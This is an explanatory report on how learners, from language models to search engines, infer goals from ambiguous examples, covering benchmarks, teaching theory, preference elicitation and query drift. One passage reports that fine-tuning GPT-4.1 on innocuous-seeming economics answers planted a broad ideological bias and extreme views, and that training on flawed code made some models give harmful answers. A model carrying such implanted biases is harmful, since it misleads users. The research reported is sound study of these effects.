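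*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts Wason's task for language models, using words instead of numbers. In one game the rule is "animals", but the opening examples are a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, which are all vertebrates. The model has 20 turns to find the rule by proposing further triples and learning whether each one fits. Over 100 games, the best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule 75 percent of the time, and the best model without extended reasoning found it 41 percent of the time. A model's current guess was most often narrower than the true rule. Any triple that fits such a guess also fits the true rule, so it can't show that the guess is wrong. Models that more often proposed triples they expected not to fit did better. The scores therefore reflect both how readily the opening examples mislead a model and how well it recovers.

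### Tests of people and language models

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a test called AmbiBench around examples that fit two goals. Each item is a sentence with the label X or Y, and each sentence has two features that could explain the label. "The duck is in the canyon", for instance, mentions an animal and also an outdoor place. There are six features in three pairs:

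- whether the subject is human, and whether the place is indoors;
- whether the sentence mentions a religious leader, and whether the pronoun is "he" or "she";
- whether the sentence contains a proper noun, and whether it contains a negation.

In one experiment, people and models saw one sentence labelled X and one labelled Y, then labelled a new sentence. When the instruction didn't name the relevant feature, people and many of the models scored about 50 percent, the same as guessing. The exception was negation, which people got right every time. They seem to have noticed "not" and assumed it was the relevant feature, which would have misled them if the goal had been proper nouns. When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on all but one of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Both were large and had been trained on human feedback,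 and models that lacked either the size or the training did poorly.

In another experiment, participants received no instruction and labelled 20 sentences in a row, learning the correct answer after each. If the two features vary independently and each is present half the time, every sentence after the first has an even chance of ruling out one candidate. The chance that both candidates still fit is 1 in 16 after five sentences and about 1 in 500,000 after 20. Tamkin and colleagues compared both people and models with an ideal learner that guesses until only one candidate remains and is always right after that. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the people, who may have been tired or distracted, but every model fell well short of the ideal learner.

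The researchers also fine-tuned an older model, davinci, on just 272 ambiguous example sets from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. The model then performed as well as text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on similar examples in which only one feature varied did not improve its performance. The model had apparently learned to use later examples to decide between features, not just to recognise them.

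OpenAI's 2022 models are long out of date, but later tests also find strong preferences. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models strongly preferred some features, such as the sentiment of a text over its punctuation. Adding an instruction or using more meaningful labels could shift a preference, but strong ones were hard to overcome.

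Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o, on the number game and on a version with cities. Austin, Dallas and Houston, for example, suggest Texas more strongly than they suggest the United States. With a plain prompt, the models showed little sign of the size principle. Llama-3-8B said yes to 85 percent of the numbers it was asked about, compared with 24 percent for people. GPT-4o answered questions about the properties of single numbers almost perfectly. When the prompt listed those properties, for instance that 64 is even, a square and a power of two, most of the models began to favour smaller rules, and GPT-4o's answers on numbers came close to people's. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o seems to have had the knowledge it needed but not used it to come up with candidate rules.

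Bazigaran and Sohn found a different weakness in OpenAI's o1-mini. After a single example, it hardly went beyond the number it had seen, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers or multiples. A learner with no prior that picks whichever goal makes the examples most likely behaves the same way, because after one example that goal is to accept only that number. After four examples, o1-mini matched the Bayesian model about as closely as people did.

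These comparisons measure how closely a model's answers resemble people's, not whether they are correct. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers in the number game were very different from people's, but noted that there is no right answer about whether 30 belongs with 60. But if a person is using the examples to convey a goal, similarity to that person's answers is what matters.

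When examples fit two patterns, the one a model follows can change abruptly during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models sums whose answers ran in order: 8 − 7 is 1, 1 + 1 is 2, 192 − 189 is 3. Next came 68 − 60. A model that does the sum answers 8, and one that continues the run answers 4. They tested saved copies of one open model, OLMo3-32B, from different points in its training. After 2.17 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), it was right 81 percent of the time. After 2.19 trillion it was never right, and after 2.21 trillion it was right 81.7 percent of the time. Its scores on ordinary tests were stable throughout.

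The jumps appeared on other ambiguous tasks too, and a copy that did well on one dataset often did badly on another of the same kind. Larger models did the sum more often, but they showed the same jumps on harder tasks. The researchers studied models partway through training, so the results may not carry over to finished chatbots, but they show that the same examples can convey different goals to two copies of a model that look equally capable.

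A correct answer doesn't show which of the possible rules produced it, so it can help to ask for the rule as well. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), models had to infer from examples how to transform a grid, and give both the resulting grid and the rule in words. People then judged whether the rule was the right one. The stated rules almost always matched the models' grids, even when the grids were wrong.

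### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

A developer can put examples in the *prompt*, the text a model receives when someone uses it. The developer can also train the model on them, which changes its *weights*, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. The same examples can lead to different goals depending on which method is used.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a small puzzle. In a version with colours and shapes, a red square and a red circle are labelled "dax", a blue circle is labelled "wug", and the learner has to label a blue square. Colour alone explains all the labels, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule labels it "wug". A learner that compares the new item with each example finds it equally similar to the red square and the blue circle, so it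 favours neither label.

Small models trained from scratch on artificial data always followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training, but were evenly split when the examples were in the prompt. The researchers then put a puzzle of this kind in the prompt of a language model with 70 billion weights, already trained on web text. It partly followed the rule, and smaller language models did so less. Training the small artificial-data models on puzzles that required rules also made them follow rules in the prompt, so the difference between learning from training and learning from the prompt isn't fixed. The study didn't test the large language model after training it on the puzzle, but later studies have compared the two methods directly in large models.

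Studies disagree on whether models generalise better from information in the prompt or from fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with invented facts that the model could not already know. One set linked fictional celebrities to descriptions, always giving the name first. After fine-tuning on these, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash almost never found the name from the description, but it nearly always did when the same facts were in the prompt. Most of the gap closed when the researchers had a model work out further conclusions from the facts and added those to the training data. The study tested how models learn facts, though, which is not quite the same as inferring a goal.

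In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models meaningless strings of symbols from an artificial language and tested whether the models could tell new valid strings from slightly altered ones. Fine-tuning generally did better than in-context learning on strings from the same language as the examples. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and worked only if the new language was close to the original. The fine-tuned and in-context versions of a model rated strings similarly when they had only partly learned the language, but their ratings diverged as they improved. Adding examples therefore doesn't guarantee that the two methods will arrive at the same goal.

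Examples of opinions on one subject can fit both a narrow goal and a much broader one. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers written in dry academic prose. The examples fit the goal "answer economics questions this way", but also "take right-wing positions in general". The model's answers moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday tastes, while its answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Training on left-leaning answers to the same economics questions had the opposite effect. On eight open questions about social groups, 28 percent of the right-leaning model's answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's.

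Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt moved its answers in the same direction, but not nearly as far. The comparison is uneven, because fine-tuning used all 200 examples and went through them four times. A developer could still use the prompt as a quick preview of where fine-tuning might lead, but a small shift doesn't prove that training will have a small effect.

The state of the model before fine-tuning also matters. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their saved copies on code with security flaws. In earlier studies, training on such code had made models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Although the training examples were the same for every copy, some copies became more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

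### When the learner cannot represent the goal

Now suppose the learner can't adopt the intended goal. A teacher wants numbers above 60, which is not one of the 33 rules, and gives 70, 80 and 90 as examples because round numbers come to mind first. Three rules fit: even numbers, multiples of 5 and numbers that end in 0. With equal priors and the size principle, the learner assigns a probability of 88 percent to "ends in 0", so it will wrongly accept 10 and reject 65.

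The teacher adds 75, and now only "multiples of 5" fits. With one candidate left, there is no disagreement, so the ambiguity is gone by the learner's measure, but the goal is still wrong. The learner can detect the mistake only when the teacher adds a number such as 83, which none of the candidate rules fit. Agreement among the candidates is therefore a sign of success only if the intended goal is one of them.

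Many learners never rule out every goal, because their designers allow for mistakes in the examples. In the version of Bazigaran and Sohn's model that best matched people, each example has a 15 percent chance of being random noise. Under that formula, a learner with the 33 rules treats 83 as a probable error and still assigns about 79 percent probability to "multiples of 5". This tolerance helps when people mislabel things, but it also hides the evidence that the list of goals is too short.

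A longer list of goals makes the right one harder to find. Bazigaran and Sohn's model also includes every unbroken range of numbers from 1 to 100, which adds 5,050 goals, among them "61 to 100". Of those ranges, 770 contain 70, 80 and 90, so the learner now needs more examples or a better prior. If the designer keeps adding goals until the list includes every possible set, the learner is again evenly split on whether each unseen number belongs.

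## Choosing examples that tell candidate goals apart

The firm's four angry messages about billing leave four candidate goals: "angry", "billing", "both" and "either". To see which further examples would help, one can list the types of message and work out what the system would do with each type under each goal:

| Type of message | "Angry" | "Billing" | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, about billing | pass on | pass on | pass on | pass on |
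| Angry, about a late delivery | pass on | keep | keep | pass on |
| Calm, about billing | keep | pass on | keep | pass on |
| Calm, about a password | keep | keep | keep | keep |

If the firm added a hundred more angry billing messages, it still couldn't rule out any of the four goals, because the system would pass those messages on under all of them. Calm messages about passwords wouldn't rule any out either. The middle two rows contain the *discriminating examples*, the cases where the remaining candidate goals lead to different decisions.

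Suppose the firm marks an angry message about a late delivery as wanted. This rules out "billing" and "both". If the firm also wants a calm billing message passed on, the goal is "either", and if not, the goal is "angry". If the firm had rejected the delivery message, "billing" and "both" would have remained, and its label on the calm billing message would have shown which was right. Two labels are therefore enough to identify any of the four goals, but a single label never is.

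More angry billing messages can do harm if the learner follows the size principle. Suppose 20 percent of all messages are angry and 5 percent are angry and about billing. Each angry billing message is then four times as likely if the goal is "angry and about billing" as it is if the goal is "angry". The ratio is 256 to 1 after four such messages and about 65,000 to 1 after eight. If the firm means "angry" but took its examples from the billing inbox, each new example makes the learner more certain of the wrong goal.

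Real messages differ in more than two ways. The delivery message may also be longer than the others or come from a newer customer, and either difference could explain its label. It is safer to compare two messages that differ only in the feature in question, and the firm can write its own if it has none on file. If there are only two labels and an employee mislabels the delivery message, the system settles on the wrong goal and no other label contradicts it, so it is better to label several messages of each type.

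### The fewest examples that will do

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave a general measure of how many examples a teacher needs. For each goal, take the shortest list of labelled cases that fits that goal and no other candidate. The *teaching dimension* of a set of goals C is the length of this list for the goal that needs the longest one:

TD(C) = max over goals c in C of (min over lists T that fit only c of |T|)

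For the firm's four goals, it is two. The list has to work for every learner that adopts a goal consistent with the examples. This requirement stops the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code, such as "if the first message starts with A, the goal is 'angry'".

The teaching dimension depends heavily on what kinds of goal the learner considers:

| Goals the learner considers | Examples needed |
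|---|---|
| Cases with all of r required features, out of n features | r + 1, or n if all are required |
| The same, but a goal can also require a feature to be absent | r + 2, or n + 1 if all matter |
| Cases that fall within a range on each of d scales | 2d + 2 |
| All cases, or all cases except one | one fewer than the number of goals |

Suppose the firm wants messages that are angry, about billing and from a long-standing customer, and the system records 50 features of each message. The teacher first shows a wanted message that has these three features and none of the other 47, which proves that none of the 47 is required. The teacher then shows three unwanted messages, each a near miss that lacks just one of the three features. The teacher would still need only four examples if the system recorded 5,000 features.

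The last row of the table is the other extreme. With 1,000 messages, there would be 1,001 goals: "pass on everything" and, for each message, "pass on everything except this one". The teacher has to show all 1,000 messages to convey "pass on everything", because each label rules out only one exception. Every other goal takes one example, the exception itself. If the learner stopped considering "pass on everything", the teaching dimension would drop from 1,000 to 1. Goldman and Kearns proved that whenever the teaching dimension is as large as it can be, removing one hard goal brings it down to 1.

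Some goals are much easier to state than to show with examples. Servedio proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (2001) that the number of examples needed to teach even fairly short formulas made of "and" and "or" can grow exponentially.

Finding the shortest list is also difficult. Goldman and Kearns showed that it is equivalent to the set cover problem. Each case covers the wrong goals it rules out, and the teacher wants the fewest cases that together cover all of them. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest list, but a simple alternative is to repeatedly choose the case that rules out the most remaining wrong goals. The resulting list is longer than the shortest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of goals.

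A teacher can manage with so few examples because the teacher already knows the goal. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares teaching with two other ways of learning where a cut-off lies on a scale. Say the firm wants a human to handle any dispute above a certain amount. If the system learns from n random examples, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If it chooses which amounts to ask about, it can halve the remaining range each time, so it needs ten questions to find one cut-off among 1,024. A teacher needs only two examples, such as a $300 dispute that the system should keep and a $301 dispute that it should pass on. But the teacher has to know the cut-off and the kind of rule the learner is considering, and the person giving the examples may know neither.

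### Examples that people and search systems choose

People can be poor judges of which examples will help. *Set expansion* software takes a few names, or *seeds*, and looks for the rest of their set. "Ford" and "Lincoln" could begin a list of car brands or of American presidents, and adding "Toyota" rules out presidents. A common method averages the seeds' vectors, much as Rocchio's formula averages relevant documents, so an ambiguous seed's other meaning can affect the average.

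*Helping editors choose better seed sets for entity set expansion* (2009) reports that results varied enormously with the choice of seeds, the examples used to specify a set. Seeds chosen by human editors generally did well below the average for seeds picked at random. The study looked at how typical the seeds were, how ambiguous they were and how much of the set they covered. It found that a smaller set of examples sometimes conveyed the goal better than the full one. Removing the right seeds raised *R-precision* by up to 46 percent on average, and automatic methods for choosing which to remove raised it by up to 34 percent. R-precision is the share of correct names among the first R results, where R is the true size of the set.

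Vyas and Pantel (2009), in *Semi-Automatic Entity Set Refinement*, found that most errors in set expansion are systematic and that many come from ambiguous seeds. If the seed "Lincoln" wrongly brings in Jefferson, it will probably bring in Madison and Roosevelt too, so a person who flags one wrong name can help the software remove many. Their methods for doing this raised R-precision by 26 to 51 percent on average.

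Search software can also choose the examples and ask the user to judge them. Relevance feedback traditionally uses the top results, but two copies of the same news story tell the software hardly more than one. Shen and Zhai (2005), in *Active Feedback in Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, compared three ways of choosing six documents to judge:

- the top six results;
- six results spaced out down the ranking;
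- the central document from each of six clusters of similar results.

They ran 92 queries on Associated Press news stories from 1988 and 1989, using stored relevance judgements in place of live users. They then scored the revised queries on the same stories and on stories from 1990 that had not been used for feedback. The table gives the percentage of the first ten results that were relevant.

| Documents used for feedback | Relevant ones among the six | Same stories | New stories |
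|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.6 | 29.5 |
| Top six, assumed relevant without asking | – | 34.3 | 31.7 |
| Top six, judged | 2.1 | 35.1 | 32.1 |
| Six spaced out, judged | 1.5 | 38.9 | 32.6 |
| Six cluster centres, judged | 1.3 | 39.3 | 32.5 |

The more varied documents did better even though fewer of them were relevant, but their advantage was about four points on the same stories and half a point or less on the new ones. One reason may be that the test on the same stories counted the judged documents. A relevant document at rank 21 can move up into the top ten, while one at rank 1 is already there. Shen and Zhai also reported the best settings for the two varied methods on the same stories, which inflates those methods' scores. On a second collection, with 48 queries, the gap widened when they gave the judged documents 90 percent of the weight in the revised query instead of half. The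 cluster method then scored 64.0 percent and the top six 54.4 percent, but this test also counted the judged documents.

The experiment supports avoiding near-duplicates, though the benefit for unseen documents looks small. Choosing varied examples is also only a rough substitute for choosing ones that tell candidate goals apart. An angry message about billing, an angry one about a delivery and a calm one about a password are varied, but they can't separate "angry" from "angry or about billing".

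### When rejected examples help

In the feature example above, three of the four messages that conveyed the goal were unwanted. Yet relevance feedback usually gives rejected documents little weight. The difference is that the teacher picked each unwanted message to lack exactly one required feature, while a searcher can reject only what the software happened to return.

In *A Study of Methods for Negative Relevance Feedback* (2008), Wang, Fang and Zhai studied the hardest case for a search system, in which the first ten results are all irrelevant and the user can give only negative examples. They tested methods for reordering the next 1,000 results on two collections, one of about 528,000 news articles and the other of about 1.25 million US government web pages. Rocchio's formula improved the ranking dramatically when the examples included some relevant documents, but always made it worse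 when all the examples were irrelevant.

The researchers then tried comparing each result with the rejected documents separately and marking it down if it closely resembled any one of them. They paired this with a method that ranks documents by word probabilities. On the 26 news queries that had failed in this way, *average precision*, which rewards placing relevant documents high in the ranking, rose from 0.029 to 0.036. Marking results down for resembling a single combined model of the rejected documents raised it only to 0.033. All of these scores are low, even with the best settings for each method. The share of relevant documents in the next ten results hardly changed, at about 8 percent, so many users would not have noticed the improvement.

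A further test helps explain why separate models worked better. The researchers built one model from the relevant documents a user would have seen and another from the irrelevant ones, then compared both with the next 50 results. The model of relevant documents had an average similarity of 0.0039 to relevant results and 0.0024 to irrelevant ones. The irrelevant documents had no subject in common, and their model was about equally similar to relevant results (0.0032) and irrelevant ones (0.0034).

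The same applies to the firm. Rejecting a calm message about a password rules out none of its four candidate goals. Rejecting a calm message about billing rules out two, because that message differs from the wanted ones only in not being angry. Rejected examples are therefore most useful when they are close to what the person wants.

### Active selection in legal review

Lawyers may have to find nearly all the documents relevant to a lawsuit among millions of emails and files. They label some, and software uses the labels to rank the rest. The documents they label can come from a random sample or from *active learning*, in which the software chooses what they label next. In a *continuous* review, the software keeps showing the lawyers the documents it ranks highest and learns from each label.

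Pickens, Gricks and colleagues used continuous learning at TREC's Total Recall track, where the aim was to find every relevant document. A reviewer started each topic by hand, either with a single query or by trying several, and the system then relied on feedback. They wanted to know how much difference this limited effort made. In 2014 Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman had compared active selection with random training sets on eight legal review tasks and found that active selection took less human work to reach the same recall. This makes sense when relevant documents are rare. If one document in 200 is relevant, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about five relevant documents for the software to learn from.

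The main objection to active selection is bias. If the lawyers begin with emails about a "pipeline leak", the software looks for more emails like those. It may never find emails from employees who used a code name for the leak, and the lawyers will have no reason to suspect a gap because they will keep seeing relevant documents. Random sampling doesn't depend on what the lawyers already know, but it is a slow way to find something rare. If only one document in 10,000 uses the code name, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of containing one. Lawyers can use active selection to find documents and then randomly sample the rest to estimate how much it missed.

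### Asking questions

The answer to a question can settle many more cases than a label, which settles only one. If the system asks the firm whether a customer has to be angry, a "yes" rules out "billing" and "either" at once, and nobody has to find a suitable message.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 ask the questions. The model is now long out of date, but the comparison is still useful. They recruited 388 people and tested three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person spent up to five minutes using one method. In three of the methods, GPT-4 did one of the following:

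- made up cases for the person to judge;
- asked yes-or-no questions;
- asked open-ended questions.

Other people instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, only when the task was about articles, labelled examples from a large pool. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said. The score compared the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer with the probability it gave before it knew anything about them.

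Asking questions generally improved the predictions, though for email addresses only the made-up cases made a statistically significant difference. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs on all three subjects, but the study was too small to confirm this for the bread question. For articles, GPT-4's questions did significantly better than labelled examples. People found answering the questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less.

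In the email task, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. This may have been chance, but some people didn't follow the preferences they had described. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A concrete case can expose this kind of mistake before the system relies on it.

Selecting examples carefully may not help much. In exploratory tests with language models playing the users, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between examples drawn from random, varied or uncertain cases. They cite earlier work that found much the same for examples placed in a model's prompt. But they also cite a study in which a trained model's own uncertainty helped pick out examples that showed which of two correlated features mattered.

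GPT-4 followed an instruction to ask informative questions. A more systematic approach is to assign each candidate goal a probability and ask the question with the highest expected *information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the goal. If each goal gives a definite answer, the expected gain equals the uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits. The expected gain is one bit when the system assigns yes and no equal probability, but only 0.08 bits when it is 99 percent sure of the answer. In the second case the system asks about something else, which is a problem if its confidence comes from bad examples.

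Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address this in robots. Someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee may take care to avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to a person. The robot may then wrongly infer that distance from people doesn't matter. Their method first sorts the features of the task into three groups. It uses the variance in the demonstrations to detect which features the person taught poorly, and a language model to filter out those that have nothing to do with the task. It then changes the robot's starting beliefs:

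1. For well-taught features, it keeps what the robot learned.
2. For poorly taught features, it discards what the robot learned and treats all values as equally plausible.
3. For irrelevant features, it assumes an importance close to zero.

The robot then shows the person two movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair with the highest expected information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, so the two movements tend to differ in those. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

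In simulations of two tasks, each with four relevant and four irrelevant features, the teacher neglected one or two of the relevant ones. After five questions, the robot's choices scored 13.0 percent higher on average than those of a robot that started from everything the demonstrations suggested. After ten questions, the advantage was 11.3 percent. The largest advantage in any one set-up was 30.8 percent, after four questions. The method did worse at the start when it mistook a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one and so discarded correct information.

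Merker and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people, who answered ten questions in each task. Correcting the starting beliefs and telling people what to focus on each improved the result, and doing both helped more than the two separate effects added together. Explanations made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers gave the software the correct grouping of features, so this part of the study didn't test whether it could find the gaps itself. They also told the participants what the robot should do, which is easier than working out their own goal.

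Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give it over the others. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first but results later declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. Similarly, the firm could learn that anger matters without learning whether an angry message about a trivial issue is worth an employee's time.

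### Differences the system cannot represent

All of these methods choose questions using the features and goals that the system already has. Merker and colleagues assume a list of candidate features, and in their experiments the list contained every feature that mattered. Suppose the person also wants the robot to keep the coffee away from an open notebook, but no feature records the notebook's position. The software can't distinguish two routes that differ only in how close they pass to the notebook. The expected information gain from comparing them is zero, so the robot never asks the person which route is better.

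The firm could have the same problem. Suppose it really wants to catch customers who are about to leave. All four of its original angry customers threatened to leave, and so did the one with the late delivery, while the calm customer with a billing question did not. After the two labels, "angry" is the only one of the four candidates left, so the system stops asking. But "about to leave" also fits every label. An angry customer who intends to stay would tell the two goals apart, but the system has no reason to ask about one because "about to leave" isn't among its candidates.

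Random examples can reveal that none of the candidate goals is right, though they are an inefficient way to choose between known candidates. If 2 percent of incoming messages come from angry customers who intend to stay, a random sample of 100 messages has an 87 percent chance of including at least one. When the firm labels such a message as unwanted, no candidate on the system's list will fit, just as no rule fitted 83 in the number game. Merker and colleagues cite earlier robots that check how well their available goals explain a person's actions and flag those they can't explain.

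The objection is weaker if people can answer in their own words. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one participant answered a question from GPT-4 about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant had no problem with that, but added that it would be wrong to steal the bread to get back at the corporation, a distinction the question had not raised. Users also reported that the questions brought up things they hadn't thought of themselves.

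In the firm's case, asking an open-ended question such as "Why should a person handle this message?" might be enough to bring up customers who are about to leave. Taylor's librarians relied on the same question. This works only if the person asked can give the reason and the system can then recognise such customers from their messages.

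## Query drift and how it is contained

Discriminating examples help only if someone labels them. Few searchers bother to mark results, so search software often uses *pseudo-relevance feedback*, also called blind feedback. The software treats the top results of the first search as relevant, revises the query to match them and searches again. The user sees only the second set of results.

*Query drift* is the movement of a revised query away from the original information need. It differs from ambiguity, which can exist in a single fixed set of examples. The firm's four angry messages about billing leave several goals open, and "angry" stays among them until somebody rules it out. Drift builds up as a system uses its current guess to choose new examples, and those examples can rule out the right goal. If someone wants pages about the wild jaguar and the software counts a page about Jaguar cars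 as relevant, the goal "pages about the animal" no longer fits all the examples. Drift also differs from a change of mind, because the searcher still wants the same thing.

### How a small lead grows

In the earlier index of three terms, ordered (jaguar, car, cat), the query is (1, 0, 0). A page about Jaguar cars has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a page about wild jaguars has (0.6, 0, 0.8), so both score 0.6. Suppose the top ten results happen to be seven car pages and three cat pages. Their average is (0.6, 0.56, 0.24). Rocchio's formula, with a weight of 0.75 for the average and no negative examples, changes the query to (1.45, 0.42, 0.18). Car pages now score about 1.21 and cat pages about 1.01.

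If the collection has at least ten such car pages, they now fill the top ten places. The table shows what happens if the software keeps going, each time adding 0.75 times the average of the top ten to its latest query. The last column is for a page about cars in general, (0, 1, 0), which never mentions jaguars.

| Round | Query | Jaguar cars | Wild jaguars | Cars in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
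| Original | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.45, 0.42, 0.18) | 1.21 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| 2 | (1.90, 1.02, 0.18) | 1.96 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| 3 | (2.35, 1.62, 0.18) | 2.71 | 1.55 | 1.62 |

By the third round, a page that doesn't contain the one word the user searched for outranks a page about the animal they wanted. If seven of the first ten results had been about cats, the same calculation would have favoured cat pages. Search systems usually stop after one round, but in this example one round already removes every cat page from the first ten results.

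### Better on average, worse for some queries

*Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* (Harman and Buckley, 2009) describes a six-week workshop in the summer of 2003, where 28 people from 12 organisations studied why search systems do well on some questions and badly on others. They ran eight search systems on 150 test questions, with and without pseudo-relevance feedback. Feedback raised the average precision of every system by roughly 10 to 20 percent, but within any one system it worked very well on some questions and made the results worse on others.

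One experiment measured how much the irrelevant documents harmed the results. The systems used the same top results as before, but left out the irrelevant ones using stored judgements. Average precision rose from 0.226 with the usual unchecked feedback to 0.370 in one system, and from 0.225 to 0.292 in another. These figures are upper bounds, and part of the gain may come from moving up relevant documents that the systems had already found. Some relevant documents also made the results worse in every system.

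The participants also examined 45 questions by hand, which took 11 to 40 hours of work per question. The systems returned different documents but usually failed for the same reason. The participants had expected each system to fail in its own way, because the systems did poorly on most of these questions and their scores differed. By one participant's count, all the systems emphasised one part of the question and missed another in 21 of the 45 cases. On a question about stolen or forged art, for instance, they all gave too little weight to "art".

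Two of the six systems in this analysis ran without feedback and generally missed the same things, so feedback did not cause most of these gaps. But it can widen them. If the first results are about theft in general, the words the software takes from them will be too.

Collins-Thompson (2009), in *Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization*, counted how many queries feedback helped and how many it hurt. The tests covered 700 queries on six collections and used a strong standard method, which takes 20 terms from the top 50 documents and mixes them evenly with the original query. On wt10g, a collection of web pages, average precision rose by 5.2 percent even though feedback hurt slightly more queries than it helped, which can happen when a few large gains outweigh many losses. Even on the collection where feedback worked best, with a gain of 31.9 percent, it hurt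 about a quarter of the queries, assuming that none scored exactly the same as before.

*Estimating Robust Query Models with Convex Optimization* (Collins-Thompson, 2008) gave this instability as a significant reason that web search engines made little or no use of automatic feedback at the time.

### Drift in growing word lists

Drift can do more damage in a system that runs for many rounds. *Bootstrapping* software starts with a few seed words, such as city names, and looks for phrases that tend to surround them. It uses those phrases to find new words, then uses those words to find more phrases, and so on.

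In 1999 Ellen Riloff and Rosie Jones warned that a few wrong entries can quickly spoil such a list. If a phrase that picks out places also picks out dates, the dates join the list, and the software then favours other phrases that pick out dates. To counter this, they kept only the five most reliable new entries from each run, discarded everything else the run had learned, and started again with the longer list. They rated an entry as more reliable if more phrases had led to it.

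James Curran, Tara Murphy and Bernhard Scholz used the term *semantic drift* in 2007 for what happens when a list's meaning shifts into another category. They grew several lists at once and discarded words that came up for more than one. Someone growing a list of women's names could grow a list of flowers alongside it to keep each from drifting into the other. But the method loses "Rose", which belongs on both lists, and it only prevents drift into categories that somebody thought to include.

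Mamoru Komachi and colleagues explained the drift mathematically in 2008. Suppose, for example, that one phrase occurs with both women's names and flowers, one occurs only with names, and two occur only with flowers. In each round, every phrase gets the sum of the scores of the groups it occurs with, and then every group gets the sum of the scores of its phrases. The seeds are all names, so names start with a score of 1 and flowers with 0.

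| Round | Names | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 50 | 75 |

Flowers overtake names in the third round because they occur with more phrases. If the seeds had been flowers, the scores after four rounds would have been 75 for names and 125 for flowers. With either set of seeds, the ratio of the flower score to the name score approaches about 1.62, so in the long run the ranking doesn't depend on the seeds.

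This happens because every round multiplies the scores by the same matrix, which in the example has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Repeated multiplication turns almost any starting scores towards the matrix's main eigenvector, the direction it stretches most. Komachi and colleagues showed that this applies to a simplified version of Espresso, a bootstrapping method. The full method also filters its phrases and entries in each round, so it can behave better, but the result explains why running it longer may make a list worse.

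### Anchoring to the original query

One way to limit drift is to start every round from what the person supplied. In the jaguar example, the software would add the average of its latest top ten to the original query (1, 0, 0) instead of to the latest revised one. The second round and every later one then produce the query (1.45, 0.60, 0). Pages about wild jaguars score 0.87 and pages about cars in general stay at 0.60, so the general car pages never overtake the wild jaguar pages. But pages about Jaguar cars score 1.35 and still fill the top ten. Starting from the original query stops further drift but doesn't undo the shift towards cars, because the word "jaguar" didn't favour the animal to begin with.

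For word lists, Komachi and colleagues proposed a similar remedy that gives less weight to words more steps from the seeds. If each round in the example counts a tenth as much as the one before, the total scores are 1.27 for names and 0.18 for flowers. If each round counts a quarter as much, the two groups tie at 4. The weight therefore has to fall fairly steeply with each round, which also makes it harder for the software to find names that have little in common with the seeds.

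Collins-Thompson's method combines anchoring with other limits on the revised query. It starts with the term weights from an ordinary feedback method and treats them as uncertain, much as an investor treats expected returns. It then looks for weights likely to retrieve relevant results without relying too much on doubtful or redundant terms. The user's own terms must keep a weight of at least 0.95 out of 1, and the new terms must relate fairly evenly to all the terms in the query. This second condition is based on the workshop's findings about missing parts of questions. In the table, the net share helped is the percentage of queries that improved minus the percentage that got worse.

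| Collection | Average precision, standard feedback | Net share helped | Average precision, with limits | Net share helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 1 and 2 | +31.9% | 48 | +33.2% | 59 |
| TREC 7 | +13.8% | 41 | +15.1% | 56 |
| TREC 8 | +15.5% | 43 | +14.5% | 43 |
| Robust 2004 | +13.5% | 34 | +13.9% | 38 |
| wt10g (web pages) | +5.2% | −3 | +14.0% | 27 |
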